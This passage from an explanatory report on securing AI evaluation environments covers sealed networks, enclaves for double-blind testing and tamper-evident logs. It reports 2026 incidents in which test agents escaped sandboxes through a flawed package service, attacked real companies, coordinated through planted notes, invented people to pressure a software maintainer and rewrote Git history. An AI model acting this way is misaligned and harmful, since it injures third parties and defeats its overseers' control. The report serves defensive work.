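The strictest option is a network with no cable or radio link to the outside, which closes every remote route, including any through a flawed service. The isolation holds only if people don't bridge the gap with a memory stick or a phone. Someone also has to carry software in and results out, so the release gate becomes a physical process.

Isolation is difficult in practice for a large developer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he also doubted whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring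 and testing needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

An outside evaluator often can't disconnect either. If the model's weights are on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to connect to those servers for every question. The best available seal is then an allowlist that permits only that connection.

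### Internet access left on deliberately

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says it had run a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The developers' cybersecurity classifiers were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people and organisations.

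In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI was not monitoring the test itself, so the alert came from general security monitoring. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

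Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By that count, about one in five Mythos 5 runs (9 of 43) included out-of-bounds actions. This rate is a poor guide to the model's behavior elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

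None of the agents broke out of a virtual machine, and the network rules permitted the connections they made. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents what they were allowed to do online. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. This probably encouraged rule-breaking, although some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

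### A partner's network wrongly believed closed

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several large developers, ran hacking exercises on a network that had internet access. Irregular and at least one of its clients, Anthropic, believed it had none. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got online and compromised outside organisations. Irregular told CyberScoop that it had provided the access unintentionally.

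Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six runs, that the company found by searching the records of 141,006 past runs. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real computers ran it within about an hour. In the remaining run, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one.

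The earliest incidents date from April, about three months before anyone noticed the open connection. When Anthropic published its account, it had made contact with two of the three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic's instructions made matters worse by telling the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the models mostly assumed real systems were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if it had internet access, then persuaded itself that it didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real but carried on. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic finds it mildly encouraging that this was the newest of the three models, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

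OpenAI (2026) reports a very similar incident, in which a fictional name matched a real domain and the model exploited the real website. Irregular later traced its clients' disclosures to one issue in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Anthropic, however, counts three different scenarios. Either way, several developers had relied on one company's belief about its own network, and Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet route beforehand would have helped reveal the mistake.

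### A permitted service with an unknown flaw

OpenAI's network rules blocked direct internet access from its test sandboxes but let agents fetch software from an internal package service. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents got out through that service and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In May, agents in training discovered that they could use the package service to leave notes for one another. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it, and an internal team noticed around the same time. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. The service crashed on 4 July, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took that installation offline, fixed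 what they had found and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

Within a day, agents had found another way to exchange notes and were getting online through the package service again. On 9 July one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. The outer network rules blocked it, so it went through the package service, using a previously unknown flaw. Over the following days, agents used passwords and keys that people had accidentally made public to enter Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its machines and copied four private code repositories.

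Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The design of the test also contributed. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents also became more likely to join in the longer they worked. This fits AISI's experience with its faulty instructions. An agent that can't finish a task by the permitted route spends more time looking for other routes. Removing broken tasks would therefore give agents less reason to look for ways around the seal, but the test still needs some very hard tasks to find the limit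 of a model's ability.

### What the operators changed

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on new controls. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. Under the plans in its incident report, staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and the monitoring can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. AISI also promised extra checks that each task has correct instructions and a permitted solution.

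OpenAI removed the package service from the affected environment and began requiring virtual machines for high-risk code. It also put network controls on both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster of computers, so that one mistake would not open both. But it kept some connections for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set its agents to attack these connections, the agents found flaws in almost every service that gave them limited internet access.

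On 20 September an internal research model got out again, this time during training. It used a badly configured address-lookup service to send questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* says the monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person soon began a review. The automatic stop failed, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to end the run by hand. OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October.

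OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the resulting arrangement. Sandboxes limit what the model may do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and an outer barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Strong models continuously attack the system to test whether it holds. OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone and also monitors what models do. The company says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but an earlier alert helps only if staff stop the test, and they let the run continue after receiving an alert on 27 June.

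Three American agencies published similar voluntary guidance on 16 October, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They recommend a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway for any network access that an agent needs. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that the allowlist, logs, monitors and shutdown mechanism all work.

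The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*. The document tells operators to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also tells them to limit permissions, issue short-lived credentials and practise emergency shutdowns. The failure of OpenAI's automatic stop in September is a good argument for practising shutdowns.

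The Australian guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100. But if the rate fell from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a testing programme as large as the set of 141,006 runs Anthropic searched would still produce about 140 attacks.

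### Testing the seal instead of reading the settings

Yan and colleagues tested six sandboxes with a label saying that outgoing traffic was denied, and all six could reach the internet. The label worked only with a modified version of the software that creates sandboxes, because only that version installed the blocking rules. An auditor reading the configuration would have found nothing wrong, because a setting records only what someone meant the system to do.

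The service now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. Before grading begins, it also runs a small test program inside each grading sandbox. The program tries to connect to the network and checks the result against the declared settings, along with details such as the memory limit and user account.

Testing every sandbox matters because a sample can easily miss an occasional fault. If one sandbox in a hundred is open, a check of six will find no problem about 94 per cent of the time. The Amazon service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, and the same fault rate would have left 31,000 of them open.

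In a useful live test, the tester tries to reach their own server from inside the environment and checks whether anything arrives. The test should cover a direct connection, an address lookup and each permitted service. The tester should then repeat the attempt from a computer with normal internet access to confirm that the server works, since a broken server would look the same as a successful block. Attempts from inside the environment should also trigger an alert, and someone should confirm that the alert can stop the run. The tester should repeat all of this after every change to the system, since even an update that looks harmless can reopen a route out.

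Such a test would have exposed Irregular's open connection in minutes. It would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's rules correctly blocked direct connections and the flaw in the package service was unknown. Finding such flaws takes a determined attack on each permitted service, which is why OpenAI uses its strongest hacking models. Diario TI reports that these models worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure. The American guidance likewise allows AI attackers only where their out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.

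In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is better evidence than a list of settings, but it covers only the attacks those agents could devise, and OpenAI expects stronger models to find new weaknesses. Outside evaluators have cautioned that they haven't verified all of the repairs.

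### Whether sealed tests understate what a model can do

AISI had a serious reason to leave internet access on. Real attackers can download tools and read documentation, so a model that fails in a sealed environment might succeed outside it. The developer could then release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

Sealing changes some results. Yan and colleagues ran 500 known-correct software repairs through their tests under different conditions, and blocking outgoing traffic changed the result for 11 of them (about 2 per cent). The repairs were the same, so presumably some of the tests needed the network. Sealing may hinder an agent considerably more if it has to find and install its own hacking tools.

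An open connection distorts results too. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks. A model that copies a solution scores well without having solved the problem, although breaking into Hugging Face was itself strong evidence of hacking ability. AISI's agents similarly benefited from accounts that earlier runs had left behind. Scores from an open test can therefore be too high, and they may depend on what other agents have left online.

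OpenAI's compromise is an "offline world", a stored and indexed copy of web pages that agents can search and browse. The company says that live access is unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. A stored copy can provide documentation, but it can't respond as a live service or a person would. This matters because the most worrying behaviour AISI saw was an agent trying to deceive a human maintainer, which the institute might never have seen in a sealed test with nobody to deceive.

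Evaluators could safely recreate much of that situation by building an imitation code-sharing site and having a staff member or another model play the maintainer. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes the commentator Ava Callegari's proposal to test in stages, starting with simulated networks and copies of real services, then moving to approved destinations containing decoy data. Access to outside systems would be exceptional and would require an explicit list of destinations and human approval for some actions.

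This order seems right because the people who bear the risk of an open test never agreed to take part, whereas an evaluator can allow for a sealed test's somewhat low score by treating it as a minimum. The case for live access is strongest when a sealed test has already shown that the model is close to a dangerous threshold and a better simulation can't settle the question.

### The cost to small evaluators

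OpenAI says that sealing its research systems caused great cost and delay, as staff examined each type of workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Its agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to attack the new defences. A university group or small charity can't do work on this scale.

Many tests can run in a simple environment. The hypothetical chemistry test involves no commands or software packages, and its 20,000 answers fit easily on one computer. A small team that holds the model's weights could run the model and the grader on a disconnected machine and carry the approved results out. If the model is on a developer's servers, the team has to accept that the developer may see every question and answer. The network rules and live checks that Yan and colleagues describe also take fairly little work, at least for a team with a competent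 engineer.

Small evaluators struggle most to test agents that use hacking tools, because those tests need virtual machines, simulated networks and someone who can monitor a run and stop it, even at night. They could rent an environment from a specialist, but three of the world's richest AI developers did much the same with Irregular, and one company's mistake affected all three. OpenAI has said that it will review how it agrees isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Stricter terms would make these tests safer, but they might exclude groups that can't afford to comply unless the developer or a government pays for a shared facility. The client should insist on running its own connection test from inside the environment before the first model goes in, no matter who provides it.

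## Testing when neither side may see the other's secrets

When a model runs on its developer's servers, an outside evaluator has to assume the developer can see the questions. Some evaluators can't accept this, because their questions are hazardous or because the developer might later train on them, even by accident. The evaluator could run the model on its own machines instead, but the developer would have to hand over the weights. The weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who stole them could remove the model's safeguards.

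Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the conflict in terms of sets. The model owner M and the evaluator E each have a private set P, which they want to hide from the other, and a required set R, which they need from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists if P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. The first overlap is easy to see, since evaluators often want a model without safeguards or access to its internal workings. The second is less obvious, because a developer can run the model without reading the evaluator's questions. But the developer wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the simplest way to find out is to watch what the evaluator asks.

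Developers usually promise not to log the test questions, but Bucknall and colleagues object that evaluators have no clear way to check this. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, not on the fully private set. A neutral intermediary could hold both sides' secrets, but both would have to trust it, and the developer would have to give up some control. Special hardware can perform some of the intermediary's functions.

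### How an enclave works

An *enclave* is a hardware-protected area of a computer with encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) traces its security to secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

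Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. A cloud company's engineer who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of a language model's arithmetic, needs similar protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that NVIDIA's system encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU, and that the GPU releases its session keys only after the hardware and software have passed their checks.

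Encryption would not protect the questions if the software inside the enclave sent them to the developer. Each layer of software, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program, is therefore *measured* as it loads. Measuring means computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the list of hashes, producing a statement of which software the enclave is running. This is called *attestation*. According to Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD's version treats the software that manages the virtual machines as hostile and lets the enclave prove to a distant user exactly what code it is running.

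A hash alone doesn't show which program produced it. *Reproducible builds* let the evaluator find out. The programmers publish their source code and set up the build process so that everyone who compiles the code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can read the source, build it and note the hash to expect, or ask someone it trusts to do so. If anyone has substituted a different program, one honest person can expose them by rebuilding from the published source and publicly reporting the mismatch.

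Before sending any questions, the evaluator gives the enclave a random number, which the signed report must include so that nobody can reuse an old report. The evaluator then checks the signature and compares every hash with the expected one. If they all match, it sends the questions through an encrypted channel tied to a key in the report. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights, so neither side has to rely on the other's checks.

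Both sides still have to trust the chip makers. The lowest layers of software on Intel and AMD processors are closed source, so outsiders can't rebuild them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out a similar problem with NVIDIA's GPU protection, whose design is proprietary and has no public specifications.

### Hiding code as well as data

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect a customer from a cloud company. Two customers who want protection from each other must also agree on what the enclave will run. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They approve a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and then deletes everything. After checking the attestation, they both send in their balances.

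Some of the code used in a model test may also be secret. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, may reveal how the model is built, and the evaluator's code may reveal the evaluator's scoring method. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show the other its code with the sensitive passages blacked out. A program then checks that the hidden passages call only functions on an allowlist, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can open a network connection, so the hidden code can't use them to send the test questions to anyone.

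As with Lampson's bill, the hidden code can still leak secrets through the results that leave the enclave. An evaluator's scoring code might write pieces of the model's weights into the results. Limiting the size and format of the results greatly reduces how much can leak. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up eight gigabytes. The scores from the chemistry test could hold less than a millionth of that, while the full answers could hold almost 1 per cent. A developer therefore has its own reason to prefer that only scores leave the enclave.

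### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops PySyft, open-source software that lets two organisations submit, approve and run code on data they don't want to share. In 2024 it tested the software with Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which was deliberately small. It used GPT-2, an old, publicly available model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of AISI's secret data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

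The test asked a very old model five questions. A researcher wrote it using mock versions of the model and the data, and both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. Even with everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on how to ask the questions.

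Neither side had full secrecy in the trial. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the dataset (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). Because both the model and the data were public, the trial couldn't show whether a developer's lawyers and security staff would allow proprietary weights into an enclave.

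### The 2026 tests of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on questions that Google could not see. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own private prompts to try to draw out content harmful in a Singaporean context.

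AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve set that no model had processed and covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave ran on Google Cloud. It protected the main processor's memory with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and used one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU.

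Google streamed its model's weights into the enclave, and the evaluators supplied their prompts. Under PySyft's procedure, code runs only after both sides have approved it. The side that launches the enclave pays for it and has no special power over it except to shut it down. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

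AVERI encrypted its own prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its staff grade them. It therefore saw the raw answers, although a diagram in the technical report shows only "aggregate metrics" going to the evaluator. Trask and colleagues don't publish the number of prompts or the scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety.

They put the computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, citing a 2023 NVIDIA blog post rather than their own measurements. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing firm Confidential.ai, measured the overhead on NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, also with Intel TDX. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed, but one with standard software settings could lose 30 to 40 per cent. Much of the difference comes from a delay of roughly 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a command.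 In a synthetic test, software that sent many small commands took 2.41 times as long with protection on. Bundling the commands reduced this to 1.04 times.

So the stated 5 per cent is plausible, though results from the newer chips are not direct evidence about the pilot. Even a 40 per cent loss would be tolerable for most safety tests, because they are short compared with training a model. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle, as in 2024. Larger models will also need many protected GPUs working together, which the pilot did not include.

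### Where the evaluators still had to trust Google

The allowlist works only if the hidden code uses libraries that the other side can inspect. Gemini's inference code also relied on Google's proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that handled its prompts. Google told AVERI about the gap, and AVERI accepted it. But the uninspected code ran inside the enclave and had to read the prompts to run the model, so memory encryption could not protect the prompts from it.

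AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system for itself. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build needs a private signing key, so an outsider can't produce an identical file. An evaluator could confirm that the enclave was running the system Google had published, but had to trust that the build process had produced that system from the source code.

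Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the ideal design, each side would check the chip's signature itself.

These gaps matter more because Google ran the cloud and also owned the model. The usual argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against the customer, but in the pilot, the cloud company was the party that the evaluators wanted to keep from seeing their prompts. Nothing suggests that Google looked at them, and the arrangement protects well against the most likely failure, in which prompts end up in an ordinary log and then in training data. It gives a much weaker guarantee against deliberate cheating.

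Testing on a third company's cloud, with a verification service run by the evaluator, would reduce that dependence. Government evaluators may well insist on a similar arrangement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has begun studying such methods with OpenMined under a research agreement. NIST's announcement of the agreement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), gives national security as one reason for keeping evaluation data confidential.

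### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections that chip makers sell. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint review of TDX by Google and Intel in 2025. One flaw would have let an untrusted operator read everything in an enclave even after the enclave had passed attestation, according to CRN's trade-press article *Intel*. Intel has patched that flaw and four others. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* also describe flaws that affected all of its TDX enclaves. Google installed the updates for those flaws itself.

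AMD's processors have had similar vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports using software alone. AMD has issued firmware updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software-only attack, MilanLaunchy, in which researchers extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of the first AMD processors to support SEV-SNP, the company's current enclave technology. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a leak of such secrets breaks the root of trust.

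Chip makers can't easily repair the flaws behind physical attacks. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with less than $1,000 of equipment. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to build a device that can defeat TDX and forge its attestation. The attacker must control the server's software and have brief physical access to install the device. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise to prevent physical attacks, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

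Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only chips known to be in physically secure places. This would stop outsiders from tampering with the hardware, but in the Gemini pilot it would not by itself stop Google, which owned the secure place.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can also undermine an enclave with sound hardware. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them serious, that the security company found before Meta launched a system for processing WhatsApp messages in enclaves. The system loaded some configuration files after the software was measured, so an insider could have used them to run malicious code without affecting the attestation. The attestation reports also lacked a fresh random number, so someone who broke in once could have kept reusing an old report. Meta fully fixed 16 issues,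 partly fixed four and deliberately left eight minor ones.

Another weakness is that attestation identifies software, not a particular server, so an attacker may be able to divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user has checked a genuine one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

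Whether an enclave is enough depends on the secret. To steal a set of general safety prompts, a developer's employees would have to tamper with their own company's servers just to get a better score. The gain seems too small to justify that, so an enclave is probably enough. But a foreign intelligence service might want classified nuclear questions or the weights of a powerful model with its safeguards off, and it could easily afford the equipment to attack an enclave. For those secrets, an enclave is worth having only as an extra layer inside a sealed and guarded site.

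### A verified filter can still miss hazardous text

In the chemistry test, the operators could put the release filter in an enclave along with the 20,000 written reasons. Outsiders could then confirm that the agreed filter was running. This would be useful because an operator under pressure to publish might be tempted to substitute a more lenient one.

But the hash would be the same whether the filter stopped 390 of the 400 hazardous reasons or only 40. Attestation shows which filter ran, but someone still has to measure how much that filter misses. If a laboratory tests a filter in March and attestation shows the same filter running in June, the operator can't have substituted a weaker version. The hash has to cover the classifier's weights, its blocking threshold and any word lists as well as the program. Otherwise an operator could weaken the filter through a settings file, a problem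 similar to one Trail of Bits found with WhatsApp.

The same limit applies to the software that contains an agent. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cybersecurity tests safer, because a model that altered its own test software would change the hash and immediately stop the run. This would require measuring the software throughout the run, since a hash taken at loading doesn't reflect later changes. Even continued measurement wouldn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in approved software. OpenAI's package service could have passed attestation on the day of the Hugging Face breach, because the flaw was in the genuine program.

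### What mutual secrecy leaves unguarded

In the Gemini pilot, any dangerous answers to the weapons prompts went unfiltered to AVERI's staff, who needed them for grading. The enclave hid each organisation's secrets from the other, but it did not confine these answers. An evaluator that receives such answers needs its own controlled environment, with its own readers, copying limits and release gate.

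Mutual secrecy also prevents the developer from supervising the evaluator. If the enclave held a model with its safeguards turned off, a dishonest evaluator, or someone with an evaluator's stolen credentials, could ask it for weapons instructions without the developer noticing. This is the second overlap that Bucknall and colleagues identified, and encryption makes it worse.

The developer may also lose a chance to improve the test. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that fuller access to the model would give evaluators many of the same benefits while preserving their independence. A skilled and well-funded group may get those benefits, but a small one could spend months rediscovering what the developer already knows.

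If the enclave ran the grader and released only scores, the evaluator would not see hazardous answers, but the developer would still not know what the evaluator had asked. The enclave could keep an encrypted record of every question and answer, which a vetted reader could open under rules both sides had approved before the test.

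## Records that an auditor can trust

An encrypted record of a test is useful only if it is complete and unaltered. Auditors often need it months later, after someone has found a fault and wants to know which tests it affected. A commentary in SC Media recommends that companies buying AI security tests ask in advance whether the evaluator could determine if a given customer's runs used a faulty environment configuration discovered three months later.

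### What each run has to record

The commentary recommends a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and safeguard settings, whether other customers shared the system, and a reference to the stored evidence. An evaluator could then trace a faulty configuration to the affected runs in minutes. A controlled environment also needs a log of every prompt, answer and tool call, each time a person viewed an item, and each release decision, to account for who read the raw material and what left the environment.

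The network entry should contain the result of a live connection test, since a log copied from Irregular's paperwork would have mistakenly listed the network as closed. A product name is too vague for the model entry because developers test several snapshots of the same model with different safeguards. The log should also identify the exact version of the filter used for each release decision. If someone later finds that version 3 missed a certain kind of protocol, the operator can list everything version 3 let through.

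The logging software has to run outside the sandbox and accept only new entries. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal package service and could have edited any log stored on it.

### Separating the content from the record

A full log is itself sensitive, because it contains every hazardous answer the test produced and the grader's opinion of which ones would be most useful to an attacker. But an auditor who sees only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it.

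The usual solution is to split the log. The content stays encrypted inside the controlled environment, while outsiders can inspect a separate record of hashes, times and identities.

| Event | Encrypted content | Record that outsiders may inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a run | Task and list of targets | Versions of the model, safeguards and test software; who approved the run |
| Network check | Addresses tried and replies received | Time; whether each route was open or blocked |
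| Prompt and answer | Full text, including any visible reasoning | Time and hash of each |
| Tool call | Command and output | Time, hash, and whether the system allowed it |
| Human viewing | The item on the screen | Reader's code number, item number, start and end times |
| Release decision | The item and the reasons given | Filter version, result, approver's code number |

To check an entry, the auditor asks a vetted reader to open the corresponding content and compute its hash. If it matches the recorded hash, the content has not changed since the software wrote the entry.

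A plain hash can reveal short or predictable content. If a grader's score can only be a whole number from 1 to 5, anyone can hash all five values and see which one matches. Someone with a suspected recipe could also confirm that the test had produced it. The software should add a long random number, called a *salt*, to each item before hashing it, and keep the salt with the encrypted content. The open record should also have no free-text fields, because they could leak sensitive content. Lampson wanted to restrict the format of a bill for the same reason.

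*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler division of access, under an agreement that let a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic study the unredacted transcripts while a larger group could see redacted versions. Hashing each message separately would make such redactions easier to check. A reader could confirm that the visible messages were unaltered and count the missing ones, but would still have to trust someone else's judgement that each omission was necessary.

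### How a hash chain exposes a change

The open record needs protection too, because an insider who altered an answer could also replace its hash. In a *hash chain*, the software hashes each new entry together with the previous entry's hash, so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose a log records how many chemistry answers one reader opened in each of four hours. Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new count, divides the sum by 1,009 and keeps the remainder. The starting hash is 0.

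| Hour | Answers opened | Original hash | Hash if the third count becomes 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 95 | 865 | 865 |
| 3 | 900 | 901 | 91 |
| 4 | 105 | 358 | 742 |

The 900 suggests that the reader was copying answers in bulk, so an insider changes it to 90. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 91 for the third hour, but the log shows 901. The insider can make the log consistent again by rewriting the last two hashes. But the final hash will then be 742 instead of 358, and an auditor can detect the change if the operator sent the original final hash to another organisation at the end of the shift.

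The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing the fourth count from 105 to 730 would bring the final value back to 358. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry that gives the same hash.

Git, the software that most programmers use to track changes to code, links its history with hashes in much the same way. According to Eastern Eye's *When Anthropic and OpenAI crossed the line* (2026), the agent in AISI's most serious case edited earlier comments and rewrote parts of its Git history after being challenged. Anyone who had saved the old hash could have detected the rewriting, but someone who first saw the project afterwards would have had nothing to compare it with.

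### Depositing the hash and checking single entries

The operator should deposit the latest hash with someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator or another developer. It could also publish the hash. In the 1990s the timestamping company Surety began printing a hash each week in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*. If the hash is public, the operator also can't show different versions of the log to different auditors without someone noticing.

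An insider can still rewrite anything logged since the last deposit, so hourly deposits would leave at most an hour of entries exposed. Each deposit is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about salted content.

Checking one old entry in a simple chain means recalculating every later hash. A *Merkle tree* makes this much faster. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the *root*, remains. With four entries, A to D, the root combines the hash of A and B with the hash of C and D. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor uses these and C to compute the root, then compares it with the deposited root.

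Such a proof requires only 15 supplied hashes for a log of 20,000 entries and 29 for a log of 481 million. The auditor can also check one entry without seeing the others. Public logs of website certificates have used Merkle trees this way for more than a decade.

### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged, and it preserves false entries along with true ones. The best remedy is to require logging before an action can proceed. For example, the server that holds the decryption keys can withhold a key until it has recorded who is requesting it and for which item. The release gate can likewise block any item that has no logged decision.

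The evaluator's own logs won't show that someone photographed a screen or sent data over a network route nobody knew about. To find unlogged activity, an auditor needs records kept by someone else, such as the developer's count of requests to its model, the cloud company's bill or traffic figures from network equipment. If the developer's servers answered 20,600 requests and the evaluator logged 20,000, the other 600 need an explanation.

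AISI discovered its July incident through its general security monitoring, which is recorded separately from the agents' own transcripts. The evidence in those transcripts had gone unread for up to three days.

### What old logs revealed in 2026

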